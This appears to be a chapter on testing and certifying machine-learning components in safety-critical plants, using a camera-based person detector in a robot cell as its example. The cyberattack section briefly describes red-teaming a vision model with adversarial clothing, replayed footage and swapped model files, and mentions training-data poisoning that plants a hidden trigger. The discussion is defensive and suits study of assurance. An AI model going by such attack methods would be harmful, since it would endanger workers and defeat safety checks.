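Other inputs are unlike anything in the training data. A visitor might arrive in a silver heat suit, or a burst pipe might fill the opening with steam. EASA expects a monitor to detect when inputs fall outside the operating limits, so that the rest of the system can respond safely. In the robot cell, the safe response is to stop the arm. The monitor needs two tests, one with strange pictures that it should reject and one with normal pictures that it should accept. If it rejects one normal picture in 10,000, it could add 86 stops a day.

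The monitor is easy to build for a model with a few numerical inputs, such as temperature and pressure, because engineers can set a range for each. EASA considers it much harder for images. An image can also be within the declared limits but unlike any in the training data. If the specification covers "all staff" and that includes the fire crew, the detector has to recognise them in fire suits, so the lack of fire suits in the training data is a gap.

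### Whether the stated confidence is right

A detector usually gives each answer a confidence score, and engineers choose the score above which it reports a person. Lowering this threshold detects more people but also causes more false stops. Engineers can plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold and pick a point that meets the requirements for both.

Some errors matter more than others. In a test that Hawkins and colleagues describe, a model and several specialists sorted the same eye-clinic patients by urgency. The model classed 13 urgent cases as routine, and one specialist did so 20 times. The number of these errors matters more to patients than a total that also counts routine cases marked as urgent. In the robot cell, mistaking a pallet for a person loses 40 seconds, but the reverse error may kill someone.

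Engineers also need to check the detector's confidence figures if other parts of the system rely on them. About 90 per cent of the answers given with 90 per cent confidence should be correct. Checking all the answers together can hide a weakness in particular conditions. Suppose the detector is 99 per cent confident that the opening is empty in each of 1,000 pictures and is wrong in ten. Its confidence matches its overall accuracy, but if all ten errors occur among the 50 pictures taken at dusk, it is right only 80 per cent of the time at dusk. The engineers should therefore check confidence separately for each condition, as they do the miss rate.

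### What proofs and explanations can add

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model has a stated property. For an image model, the property is usually that the answer for one particular picture will stay the same if its pixels change by less than a certain amount. The proof covers every such change, which testing could never do, but it applies only to that picture. Hawkins and colleagues note that a guarantee against pixel changes of less than 0.06 gives users little information about how the model performs in rain.

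Proofs work better for models with few inputs. The York guidance cites a neural network that gives drones steering advice to prevent collisions. Researchers proved that the network gives consistent alerts throughout certain regions of its input space. A factory might attempt a similar proof for a model that sets a valve from three sensor readings. For the camera, formal tools may be more useful for finding pictures that fool the detector. The developers can then add those pictures to the training data.

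EASA also asks for a mathematical limit on how much worse a model may perform in service than it did in development. One classical formula gives the maximum gap as

√[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training examples, d measures how complex a pattern the type of model can fit, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With a million pictures, a complexity of 100,000 and a δ of 5 per cent, the result is about 0.55. The formula would then allow a detector that missed 1 per cent of people in development to miss more than half of them in service. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large neural networks and accepts estimates from a large separate test set in the meantime.

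Explanation methods are meant to show why a model gave an answer, for instance by colouring the parts of a picture that influenced it most. If the colour always falls on people's yellow vests, the engineers know they need pictures of people without vests. These methods can help engineers find faults, but a sensible explanation for one picture does not guarantee a correct answer for the next, so the engineers still need test results to support a claim about the miss rate.

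### Three procedures for testing a model

AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 and EASA's learning assurance organise these tests into complete procedures.

| | AMLAS | ISO/PAS 8800 | EASA learning assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Autonomous systems in general | Road vehicles | Aviation |
| Inputs | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the model's role | Safety requirements that the vehicle's designers have assigned to the AI system | Requirements for the AI part, its operating limits and its required level of assurance |
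| Steps | Scope, requirements, data, training, verification, deployment | Requirements, data, model design, evaluation and remedies, repeated until the evidence is sufficient | Requirements, data, training, testing, conversion for the final computer, repeat testing, integration |
| Outputs | Test results, decision logs and a safety case for the component | Data records, test results and an assurance argument | Documented evidence for each numbered objective |

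AMLAS puts the most emphasis on the argument. Each stage ends with a template that links the evidence to a safety claim. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied the procedure to a car's pedestrian emergency brake and lists 34 pieces of evidence. AMLAS was written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and error.

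ISO/PAS 8800 defines a separate lifecycle for data, from requirements to maintenance. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), reviewers check that each data requirement traces back to a requirement for the AI system. In the robot cell, a requirement for pictures of people crouching at dusk might trace back to workers freeing jammed pallets on the late shift. The specification also calls for testing the model together with the processing before and after it, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains. The engineers' tests would therefore include a rule that combines nine frames.

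*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the method to a model that does not use a camera and estimates the charge left in a car battery. The case study uses ISO 26262, the ordinary vehicle safety standard, alongside ISO/PAS 8800, and treats the two as sufficient for a system without complex sensors.

EASA pays particular attention to the transfer of a model from the developer's computer to the aircraft's. Engineers often simplify a model so that it runs on smaller hardware, for example by storing its numbers less precisely, and this can change its answers. EASA therefore wants the test set run both before and after the conversion. It also excludes models that keep learning in service and will not at first accept machine learning in the most critical functions. These are still guidelines. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the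 agency opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025.

None of the three procedures specifies the miss rate a factory should aim for. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken the acceptable risk down into measurable targets for the AI. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise measures among the open questions for AMLAS.

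The robot cell shows why the choice is hard. The engineers know that the detector may miss no more than one entry in 1.7 million, but they can't convert this into a miss rate per picture until they test the trained model and see how often errors repeat from one picture to the next. Kurzidem and colleagues recommend starting with an incomplete specification and refining it with each round of results. If a requirement proves impossible to meet, they suggest renegotiating it with the people responsible for the use. The factory should then check the revised requirement against the original hazard, or it may accept whatever miss rate the detector achieves.

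## How many failure-free tests a safety claim needs

Engineers can avoid setting a miss rate per picture by counting each time a person walks into the opening of the robot cell as one trial, which passes if the arm stops in time. If every trial passes, the number of trials determines how low a failure rate the engineers can claim.

### The target for each SIL

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), lecture notes from a Norwegian university, lists the failure rates that IEC 61508 permits at each safety integrity level (SIL). The unit for these rates depends on how often the plant needs the safety function.

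| SIL | Failures per demand (less than one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (one demand a year or more, or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

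### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose the detector fails on a fraction p of entries. It gets through one entry with probability 1 − p, and through n independent entries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run is good evidence only if a detector as bad as p would be unlikely to produce it. For a confidence level C, engineers therefore require

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

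n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95 per cent confidence, a claim of less than one failure in 100 trials requires 299 trials without a failure, and a claim of less than one in 1,000 requires 2,995. When the claimed limit on the failure probability, p, is small, the number of trials required is about 3/p at 95 per cent confidence and 4.6/p at 99 per cent.

The same rule applies to hours. To claim less than one failure per million hours, the upper limit of SIL 2, a plant needs about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give 300,000 hours for the SIL 1 limit and 300 million for SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, give the same figure for SIL 4 but require 3 million hours for SIL 1, which is enough to meet the SIL 2 limit.

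Ninety-five per cent confidence means that a detector failing at rate p or worse would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the detector has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the limit.

A good detector can also fail the test. One that misses a person once in 2,000 entries, half the claimed rate of one in 1,000, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a miss. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore limits both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. To give this detector about a four in five chance of passing, the engineers would need about 20,000 trials and have to allow up to 12 misses.

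### What one failure does to the count

If the detector misses somebody during the 2,995 trials, the engineers can't make the claim. They could instead have chosen a test that allows one failure. The chance of seeing no failures or one must then be small:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C

This raises the required number of trials from 299 to 473 for p = 0.01, and from 2,995 to 4,742 for p = 0.001. The engineers have to choose the longer test before they start. If they plan 2,995 trials and extend to 4,742 only after a miss, a detector that fails once in 1,000 entries gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent.

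Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, repeat an older recommendation to count a failure along with all earlier results and assume that the fix changed nothing. Developers may prefer to fix the fault and restart the count from zero. In the paper's example, an assessor who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely needs 4,602 successes to be 99 per cent sure that the next 46 demands will succeed. The total rises to 9,229 after one failure and 13,855 after two.

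The record should also show whether the failure was a missed person or a false stop. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculate how much further testing an assessor needs to regain confidence after a single error. In one case, distinguishing the two types of error raises the amount of testing needed about a thousandfold. In another, no amount of testing is enough. This happens when the assessor cannot rule out that a good detector makes only false stops and practically never misses anyone, because a single miss is then overwhelming evidence that the detector is not good.

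### The detector against the SIL limits

It is easy to use the wrong column of the SIL table. Suppose people enter a quieter cell 500 times a year, and tests support a claim of one miss in 1,000 entries. The hourly column applies because the cell has far more than one demand a year. The detector would miss someone 0.5 times a year, and dividing by 8,760 hours gives about 5.7 failures in 100,000 hours. That is almost six times the upper limit of SIL 1, the lowest band, so the detector doesn't qualify for any SIL. The per-demand column would wrongly place it in SIL 2.

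To reach SIL 1 in this cell, the detector may miss at most one entry in about 5,700. Showing this takes about 17,100 failure-free trials, which would last 12 days at one staged entry a minute, day and night. The original cell has 40 entries a day and needs SIL 2, so the detector may miss at most one entry in 1.7 million. The test would then need about 5 million failure-free trials and take nine and a half years at the same rate.

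These comparisons are only approximate. The SIL applies to the whole chain from camera to brakes, so the detector can use only part of the permitted failure rate. Engineers also normally calculate the hourly figure from random hardware faults, and they limit software faults through careful development, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* explains. Braband and Schäbe argue that a trained model's errors should count towards the allowance for random failures because they are statistical. This seems right for the detector, since it can miss a crouching worker even if it is carefully programmed.

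Meeting the numerical target isn't enough to claim a SIL either. Lundteigen points out that the SIL also determines how strict the requirements are for hardware, software, procedures and tools, and that the numerical measures leave out some types of failure.

The failure rate also depends on how the controller combines pictures. The sign detector in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) confirms a sign only after enough separate detections. If the robot cell's controller likewise needs a detection in at least two of ten pictures, the function fails when the model misses nine or more.

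### What the formula assumes

Ladkin and Littlewood warn against "plugging in the numbers" from a log of past operation. The formula is valid only if the trials are independent, the chance of failure is constant, the mix of inputs is the same in testing as in future use, and every failure is recorded.

Five thousand entries by the same ten workers are not 5,000 independent trials. Salako and Muhammad show that when an assessor has even a small doubt about independence, conservative confidence first rises as failure-free trials accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failures may come from a long spell of easy conditions, such as a bright summer with no jammed pallets at the robot cell, and more failure-free trials cannot rule that out.

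Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs must be exactly the same in the new plant as in the old one. They describe software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the old plant but sometimes occurs in the new one, the software will fail there despite its perfect record. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. No factory can guarantee identical pictures, so its engineers have to argue that the remaining differences do not matter. They can't just reuse old test films, because existing test cases often do not follow the distribution of real use, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes.

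The count also belongs to one unchanged system, so retraining the detector puts the earlier trials in doubt.

### Where testing alone runs out

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates the test time for a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Running one copy until its first failure would take about 1.14 million years, and running 10,000 copies at once would take about 114 years.

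Engineers could also try to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. According to a calculation based on data from a real program, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes if the trend continued, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, researchers in software reliability, also concluded in 1993 that failure-free testing alone could not establish such "ultra-high" reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

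Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, restate their calculation. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car does no worse, its developer needs

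n = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years.

### Using evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods reduce the count by giving credit for earlier evidence, such as design checks. Before the test, the assessor states a belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and then updates it with the results. Few assessors can justify a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, they therefore make only a limited statement, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some target ε, and use the least favourable prior that fits it.

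If the test produces no failures, the least favourable prior puts the 90 per cent exactly at ε and the other 10 per cent just above the limit p. The good case starts out 9 times as likely as the bad one. To reach 95 per cent confidence, it must become 19 times as likely, so the test has to supply a factor of 19/9:

n ≈ ln(19/9) / (p − ε)

With 90 per cent prior confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, the method gives the 69 million miles that Zhao and colleagues report, a quarter of the RAND figure. With only 10 per cent prior confidence, the factor is 171 and the requirement rises to 476 million miles, more than with no prior at all. The method is more practical for undemanding targets. If a vehicle on a restricted industrial site is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that it is ten times better than that, fewer than 1,000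 failure-free miles are enough, compared with about 3,000 under the classical formula.

For the detector at SIL 2, the same strong prior would cut the test from 5 million entries to 1.4 million. At 40 entries a day, the test would still take 95 years.

The 90 per cent confidence is also hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, but a robot cell with such a subsystem would not have to rely on the detector. Without one, the confidence would have to come from tests of the model, which can't support a claimed miss rate anywhere near as low as one in 17 million entries.

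A prior that looks neutral can be optimistic. Salako and Muhammad started with the assessor who treated every failure rate as equally likely, but kept only the probabilities this implied for three broad ranges of failure rate. Under the least favourable prior consistent with those probabilities, the number of successes required rose from the 4,602 to 46,861.

### Faster and simulated tests

Accelerated testing helps when demands on a system are rare and engineers can run each one quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that the test that takes 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second would take 1.3 years for a system with one input a day, if each input still took a tenth of a second to test. At that speed, a computer could work through 5 million filmed entries in about six days, but the engineers would still need 5 million realistic, independent films with the correct answer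 for each.

They could instead concentrate on the dangerous cases. Suppose one entry in 50 involves a crouching worker and the detector never misses anyone else. It is then allowed to miss one crouching worker in about 33,000, and 100,000 failure-free trials with crouching workers would be enough. This works only if they know how often people crouch and have separate proof that the other 49 entries are safe.

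Difficult tests help find faults but do not always improve safety the most. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Fixing many of those may help less than fixing one fault that causes failures often. The paper also compares testing in ordinary driving with testing that divides effort equally among a set of scenarios. If a fault occurs in just one of 20 scenarios, the equal division finds it sooner only when that scenario makes up less than a twentieth of ordinary driving.

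Simulation can supply the missing trials if its failure rate matches the real-world rate. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones. They require 95 per cent confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other. The data give only 83 per cent, so the simulator fails, but an improved version passes.

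The method works there because near misses are common. The paper acknowledges that when failures are very rare, a small real sample will usually contain none. If the robot cell's detector misses none of 500 real entries, its true miss rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, about 10,000 times the SIL 2 limit. Agreement between the simulator and that sample would prove very little, so the engineers would also need evidence that the simulator models light, dust and bodies correctly.

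### Human benchmarks and near misses

Comparing a system with people sets a target but does not reduce the number of trials needed, and can increase it, because a small improvement is hard to detect. By the RAND method, it would take about 5 billion miles of driving to show that driverless cars have 20 per cent fewer fatalities than human drivers. The comparison also assumes that both drove in similar conditions. In the robot cell, no person does the detector's job, so the natural benchmark is the laser scanner, which sets a much higher standard than a tired driver.

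Near misses happen more often than accidents, so they are quicker to count. In the robot cell, a near miss might be a stop with less than a tenth of a second to spare. If the engineers knew that the detector made 1,000 such late stops for every complete miss, the SIL 2 limit would correspond to one late stop in about 1,700 entries. They could check that with 5,000 trials instead of 5 million.

This works only if the ratio is known and stays the same. Developers of driverless cars have a similar measure in disengagements, when a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning but unsuitable as the basis of a safety claim. For the detector, late stops and complete misses may have different causes. In dim light it might recognise everyone else slightly late but never recognise a crouching worker. Better lamps would then prevent most of the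 late stops but leave the crouching worker in as much danger as before.

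## Testing the complete system before start-up

Even if a detector recognises every person, someone can still be beside a moving robot arm if the detector's signal reaches the brakes too late. Engineers therefore also test the complete system, including the camera, network, controller, brakes and the staff who work with it. They begin with a computer model of the robot cell, where mistakes can't injure anyone, and replace the simulated parts with real ones step by step.

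### The order of the tests

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends this order for plants that add AI to their control systems. Early tests should run on equipment set aside for testing and can be crude, because crude tests are quick to repeat. More realistic equipment comes later, and the working plant comes last, after "sufficient testing" elsewhere. The guidance does not say how much is sufficient, so each plant has to set its own conditions for moving on. For the robot cell, they might look like this:

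| Step | What goes in | What engineers measure | What must pass before the next step | What only a later step can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The detector, filmed entries and a computer model of the arm | Whether the arm stops in time | Every planned scenario, in a simulator that matches real data | Mistakes in the control program |
| Virtual controller | The control program, running on an ordinary computer | Stop, reset and fault logic | Every path through the program | Real delays |
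| Hardware in the loop | The real controller and vision computer, connected to the simulated arm | Response time, reaction to faulty signals | The slowest response and every planned fault | Real brakes, loads and wiring |
| Factory acceptance test | The finished cell at the integrator's works | Each function in the specification | All safety functions, with minor faults listed for correction | The plant's light, dust and floor |
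| Installation and site acceptance test | The cell in its final position | Wiring, software versions, camera position, stopping time | Agreement with the drawings and specification | Trouble with neighbouring equipment |
| Site integration test | The cell, connected to the plant's conveyors, alarms and networks | Stops, restarts and alarms across the line | All connected equipment working together | How people behave on ordinary shifts |
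| Shadow operation | Live pictures, while a laser scanner protects people | Missed people and false stops | No unexplained miss, and few enough false stops | What people do once the detector controls the arm |

A virtual controller can run thousands of sequences overnight, for example to check that pressing the reset button after a fault never restarts the arm on its own. The 61508 Association wants such tests to cover every logic path in the program. Engineers can do this for the control program but not for the neural network, which has no comparable list of paths.

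In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real controller sends its stop signal to a simulated arm. Engineers can then test a brake failure at full speed without destroying a robot.

### How far to trust the simulator

A simulator is useful only if it responds as the real plant does. To check this, engineers feed it the inputs from a period of real operation and compare its results with what happened. They should use data they did not use to adjust it, and decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept. The comparison must also cover the quantities that matter for safety. For the robot cell, the stopping distance under each load matters much more than the motors' average power consumption.

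A trial at a German research factory shows how a reasonable-looking check can fall short. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI controller that learned by trial and error to run a heating network with two combined heat and power units, a gas boiler and a heat store. It learned in a simulator that the engineers had adjusted using real measurements. Over a two-day check, the simulator's totals differed from the measured ones by 6 per cent for electricity and 5 per cent for gas. The team then compared the AI with the factory's conventional controller in the simulator and in the real network.

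| | Simulation (90 days): conventional | Simulation (90 days): AI | Real network (3 days): conventional | Real network (3 days): AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kilowatt-hour | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Average run of the heat and power units, hours | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |

The AI was 18 per cent cheaper than the conventional controller in simulation but about 4 per cent more expensive in reality. Its real temperature shortfall was almost four times the simulated one. The real runs lasted only three days and began from different temperatures, so the exact size of the gap between simulation and reality is uncertain.

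The conventional controller had the same temperature shortfall in both settings, so checking the simulator with that controller alone would have suggested that it predicted temperatures very well. Unlike the conventional controller, the AI kept the heat store in constant use, switched often between charging and discharging it, and never turned on the second heat and power unit. Engineers therefore need to check a simulator under the operating patterns that the new controller produces. Energy totals are also a weak test, because an error at noon can cancel out an opposite error at midnight.

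When the engineers adjusted the simulator, several of its settings had already ended up at the edge of the range they allowed. Lademann and colleagues take this as a sign of remaining errors in the model or the measurements.

As a precaution, engineers can vary the uncertain settings and require the AI to pass with the least favourable ones. In the robot cell, they might repeat every simulated stop with brakes 20 per cent weaker than the maker states. After the first real stops, they should compare the results with the simulator's again and correct any errors in the simulator.

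### Acceptance tests at the works and on site

IEC's *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024) defines the acceptance tests. In a factory acceptance test, usually at the supplier's works, the parties inspect and test the system to show that it meets its specification. A site acceptance test shows that the installation is correct, and a site integration test shows that all the parts work together. The parties record every problem on a "punch list", along with the correction, who is responsible for it and the completion date. The standard is for process plants, so it does not cover robot cells, although their builders could use the same method.

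The standard's checklists cover restarts, alarms, operator screens and the changeover to back-up hardware, but they exclude the validation of safety systems and "advanced process control", which includes model-based software that directs a process. An AI optimiser that adjusts a reactor's temperature probably belongs in that category. If the contract only calls for acceptance tests to this standard, the owner could therefore receive a well-tested control system containing an untested AI program. The contract should list the AI tests separately.

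A system that passes its tests at the supplier's works may perform differently on site. The integrator's hall may have steady lighting and a clean floor, while in the factory the evening sun shines through the roof windows onto wet concrete. The 61508 Association wants evidence of performance after installation, such as how long a valve takes to close. For the robot cell, this means timing the stop again on site with real castings.

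Process plants then start up in two phases. In cold commissioning, engineers run the equipment with water or another harmless substance, and in hot commissioning they use the real chemicals. Water is harmless if it leaks, but engineers can't use it to test how an AI controller handles a reaction that produces its own heat. Foam castings would have the same drawback in the robot cell, because the arm stops sooner with a light load.

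Some AI systems give different results when engineers repeat a test with the same input, according to *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a report by the assurance firm DNV for Norway's offshore safety regulator. A single pass from such a system means little. Even ten passes in a row are weak evidence, since a system that fails a quarter of the time has a 6 per cent chance of passing all ten.

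### Response time and safety distance

The distance between the detection zone and the arm depends on how quickly the whole system responds. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, contains the rules for machines. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the main formula:

S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

S is the minimum distance between the point of detection and the danger zone, and K is the speed at which a person approaches. T is the time from detection until the machine is safe. D<sub>DS</sub> allows for how far part of the body can get past the device before the device reacts, and Z covers other uncertainties, such as measurement errors and weakening brakes. The standard sets K at 2 metres a second for hands and arms and 1.6 for walking. The walking speed can be used when the distance is more than half a metre, as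 it is here.

In the robot cell, the danger zone is everything within the arm's reach, so the arm's movement adds nothing to the required distance. (A mobile robot needs an extra term for the distance it travels.) Recognising a person, passing on the signal and braking take 1.5 seconds in all, so K × T is 2.4 metres, which uses all the available distance and leaves none for the two allowances. If D<sub>DS</sub> is 0.2 metres and Z is 0.1 metres, the cell needs 2.7 metres. Without more space, the detector must recognise a person about 0.2 seconds sooner, after eight pictures instead of ten.

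Now suppose the factory moves the model to a shared computer in another building, which adds 0.2 seconds of delay. The extra distance is

1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 metres

and the total rises to just over 3 metres. If the factory cannot provide it, the detector loses two more pictures and has only six. Even if its errors were independent, its chance of missing a crouching person every time would rise from about one in a million to one in 4,096.

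Engineers can calculate the stopping time T from the parts, or measure it ten times and use the highest result. Ten measurements work well for brakes, whose stopping time varies little. But a computer running a neural network might be slow only once in 100 stops, and ten measurements would miss that about 90% of the time.

Average response times are even less suitable. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), written for ships and offshore installations, includes an example in which the system must respond to operators' commands within one second on average and within 1.2 seconds in 95 per cent of trials. One command in 20 could still take much longer. A conventional timer sets a firmer limit for the robot cell by stopping the arm whenever the detector responds late, and the engineers can use the timer's deadline in the formula.

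The formula does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine. It also assumes that the device detects anyone who approaches. The vision devices that ISO lists compare the scene with a reference pattern or measure depth with two cameras, and neither method uses a model trained to recognise people. Correct spacing gives the detector enough time to work, but only the model tests can measure how often it recognises someone within that time.

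### Lost signals, operating limits and fallback

In fault injection, engineers cause faults on purpose to see how the system responds. In the robot cell, they can unplug the camera, freeze its picture, delay network messages and cut the power to the vision computer. They should try each fault at the worst moments, such as when the arm is swinging a heavy casting at full speed or when someone is pressing the reset button.

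Bureau Veritas recommends testing four states. In the robot cell, everything works in the normal state, while in a degraded state one lamp might be out but there is enough light to continue. In the fall-back state, a safeguard has acted, such as by stopping the arm when a camera fails. In the contingency state, the safeguards have failed too, and staff must follow an emergency procedure. Bureau Veritas's example test report requires the system to recover within two seconds. A person walks 3.2 metres in that time, so the robot cell would need a much stricter limit.

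Tests at the operating limits should cover conditions just inside and just outside each limit. If the specification sets a minimum light level for the cell, the detector must work at that level, and the arm must stop when the light drops below it. Engineers also need to test the limits in combination, because the cell may pass with dim light, a dusty lens and the heaviest casting separately but stop too late when all three occur together.

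For equipment that cannot simply stop, CISA calls for a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, with set thresholds for the switchover. The switchover can be dangerous. Suppose an AI program has opened a furnace's fuel valve to 60 per cent, while the conventional controller still has an old setting of 30. If the controller applies that setting when it takes over, the valve's opening will halve at once, which may put out the flame. Engineers should therefore test the switchover at many valve positions, including those that only the AI would choose.

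The switch back to AI needs testing too. In the Darmstadt heating network, the conventional controller took over if the temperature in a storage tank left its permitted range, and the AI resumed once the temperature had recovered. If the AI repeats the same mistake, control can keep switching between the two. A long test that counts these switches would reveal the problem.

### Alarm load and the operator's reaction

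If a plant relies on its operators to catch the AI's mistakes, engineers have to test whether they can. CISA advises comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose a model checks 200 pumps every hour and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks, or 48 times a day. If one pump a week is really failing, operators get 336 false alarms for every real one, and they will probably stop checking the alarms long before the real one. Before start-up, engineers can replay a busy week's data in the control room and count the alarms from all systems together.

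Markussen and colleagues point out that an AI program may meet a situation it was not trained for without any alarm sounding, and that operators find small deviations hard to spot. A faulty sensor can mislead both the AI and the operator. Their report recommends looking for ways to detect unsafe conditions automatically and independently of the AI.

A simulator drill shows whether operators have enough time to respond to a fault. Suppose a furnace becomes dangerous ten minutes after an AI program starts to overheat it. If the operators need six minutes to notice, two to find the cause and three to cool the furnace, they are a minute too late even though nobody made a mistake. The drill should include night shifts and staff who have not been told which fault to expect. It should also include manual operation, because CISA warns that people who rely on AI can lose the skill to run equipment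 without it.

Good results in a drill justify only limited credit for human intervention. According to Markussen and colleagues, the standards recommend crediting a protection that needs human action with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. The standards also require engineers to assume that a control function without a safety integrity level will have a dangerous undetected fault more than once in ten years. If each uncorrected fault leads to an accident, engineers therefore cannot claim less than one accident a century for an AI controller watched only by an operator. For a hazard that could kill many people, the plant would normally need an automatic guard as well.

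### Cyberattack

An attacker can create faults that would never happen by chance. Someone with access to the robot cell's network could feed the controller old footage of an empty opening, and the arm would keep moving while a worker walked in. The frame counter that detects a frozen camera would not help, because an attacker can forge its numbers. One defence is to put a small lamp in the camera's view that flashes in an unpredictable pattern, and have the controller check that the same pattern appears in the images.

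CISA recommends regular "red teaming", in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. For the robot cell, they might replace the model file with an altered copy, flood the network with messages, or wear clothing with a pattern designed to fool the detector. They could also try to reach the controller through the remote connection the supplier uses for maintenance. The cell passes if the arm stops or the attack has no effect on it. The specialists should run these tests on a copy of the system, away from people and production.

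Attackers can also tamper with the training pictures before the model reaches the plant. Tests on site may not reveal this, because a model can work normally until it sees a sign the attacker chose. The developer therefore has to control who can change the pictures and keep a record of every change.

The general test documents leave most security testing to other documents. IEC's acceptance standard includes only a few network checks and refers readers to IEC 62443 for security, while Bureau Veritas refers them to its separate cybersecurity rules. A plant that follows only the acceptance checklist could therefore start up before anyone has tried to attack the AI.

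### Shadow operation and trials in real plants

In shadow operation, the AI receives live data, but its outputs are only recorded. The laser scanner still stops the arm, and the engineers compare its signals with the detector's. The scanner reacts to up to 100 pallets and people a day. Whenever it reacts and the detector reports nobody, an engineer can check the video to see whether the object was a pallet or a missed worker.

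A month of this yields about 1,200 entries by people. If the detector misses none of them, the engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 400, which is far short of the required one in 1.7 million. The month is more useful for finding situations the engineers didn't expect, such as a cleaner with a large machine who comes only on Sundays. It also yields about 26 million pictures, but most show an empty opening, so the engineers learn much more about false stops than about missed people.

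Shadow operation cannot show how people will respond to the detector. While the scanner controls the arm, every pallet stops it. Once the detector lets pallets through, workers may start walking beside them to save time. Half-hidden people would then be much more common than they were in the shadow test.

Shadow testing also suits detectors better than controllers. If an AI program recommends more heat and the conventional controller doesn't supply it, the next temperature reading shows the effect of the conventional controller's action. In the Darmstadt network, a shadow test could have recorded the AI's repeated recommendations to switch the heat store, but not the temperature shortfall that the switching caused. Engineers eventually have to give an AI controller control of real equipment to see the results of its decisions.

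Yokogawa (2022), an automation supplier, tested its AI in stages, first on a training system in 2019 and then on a simulator of an entire plant in 2020. Yokogawa's *“A world's first” is now routine* explains that the AI then learned on a simulator of a real distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant. Operators at first entered the AI's values by hand, and in early 2022 it controlled the column directly for 35 days. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the plant's owner adopted the system after almost a year of further testing.

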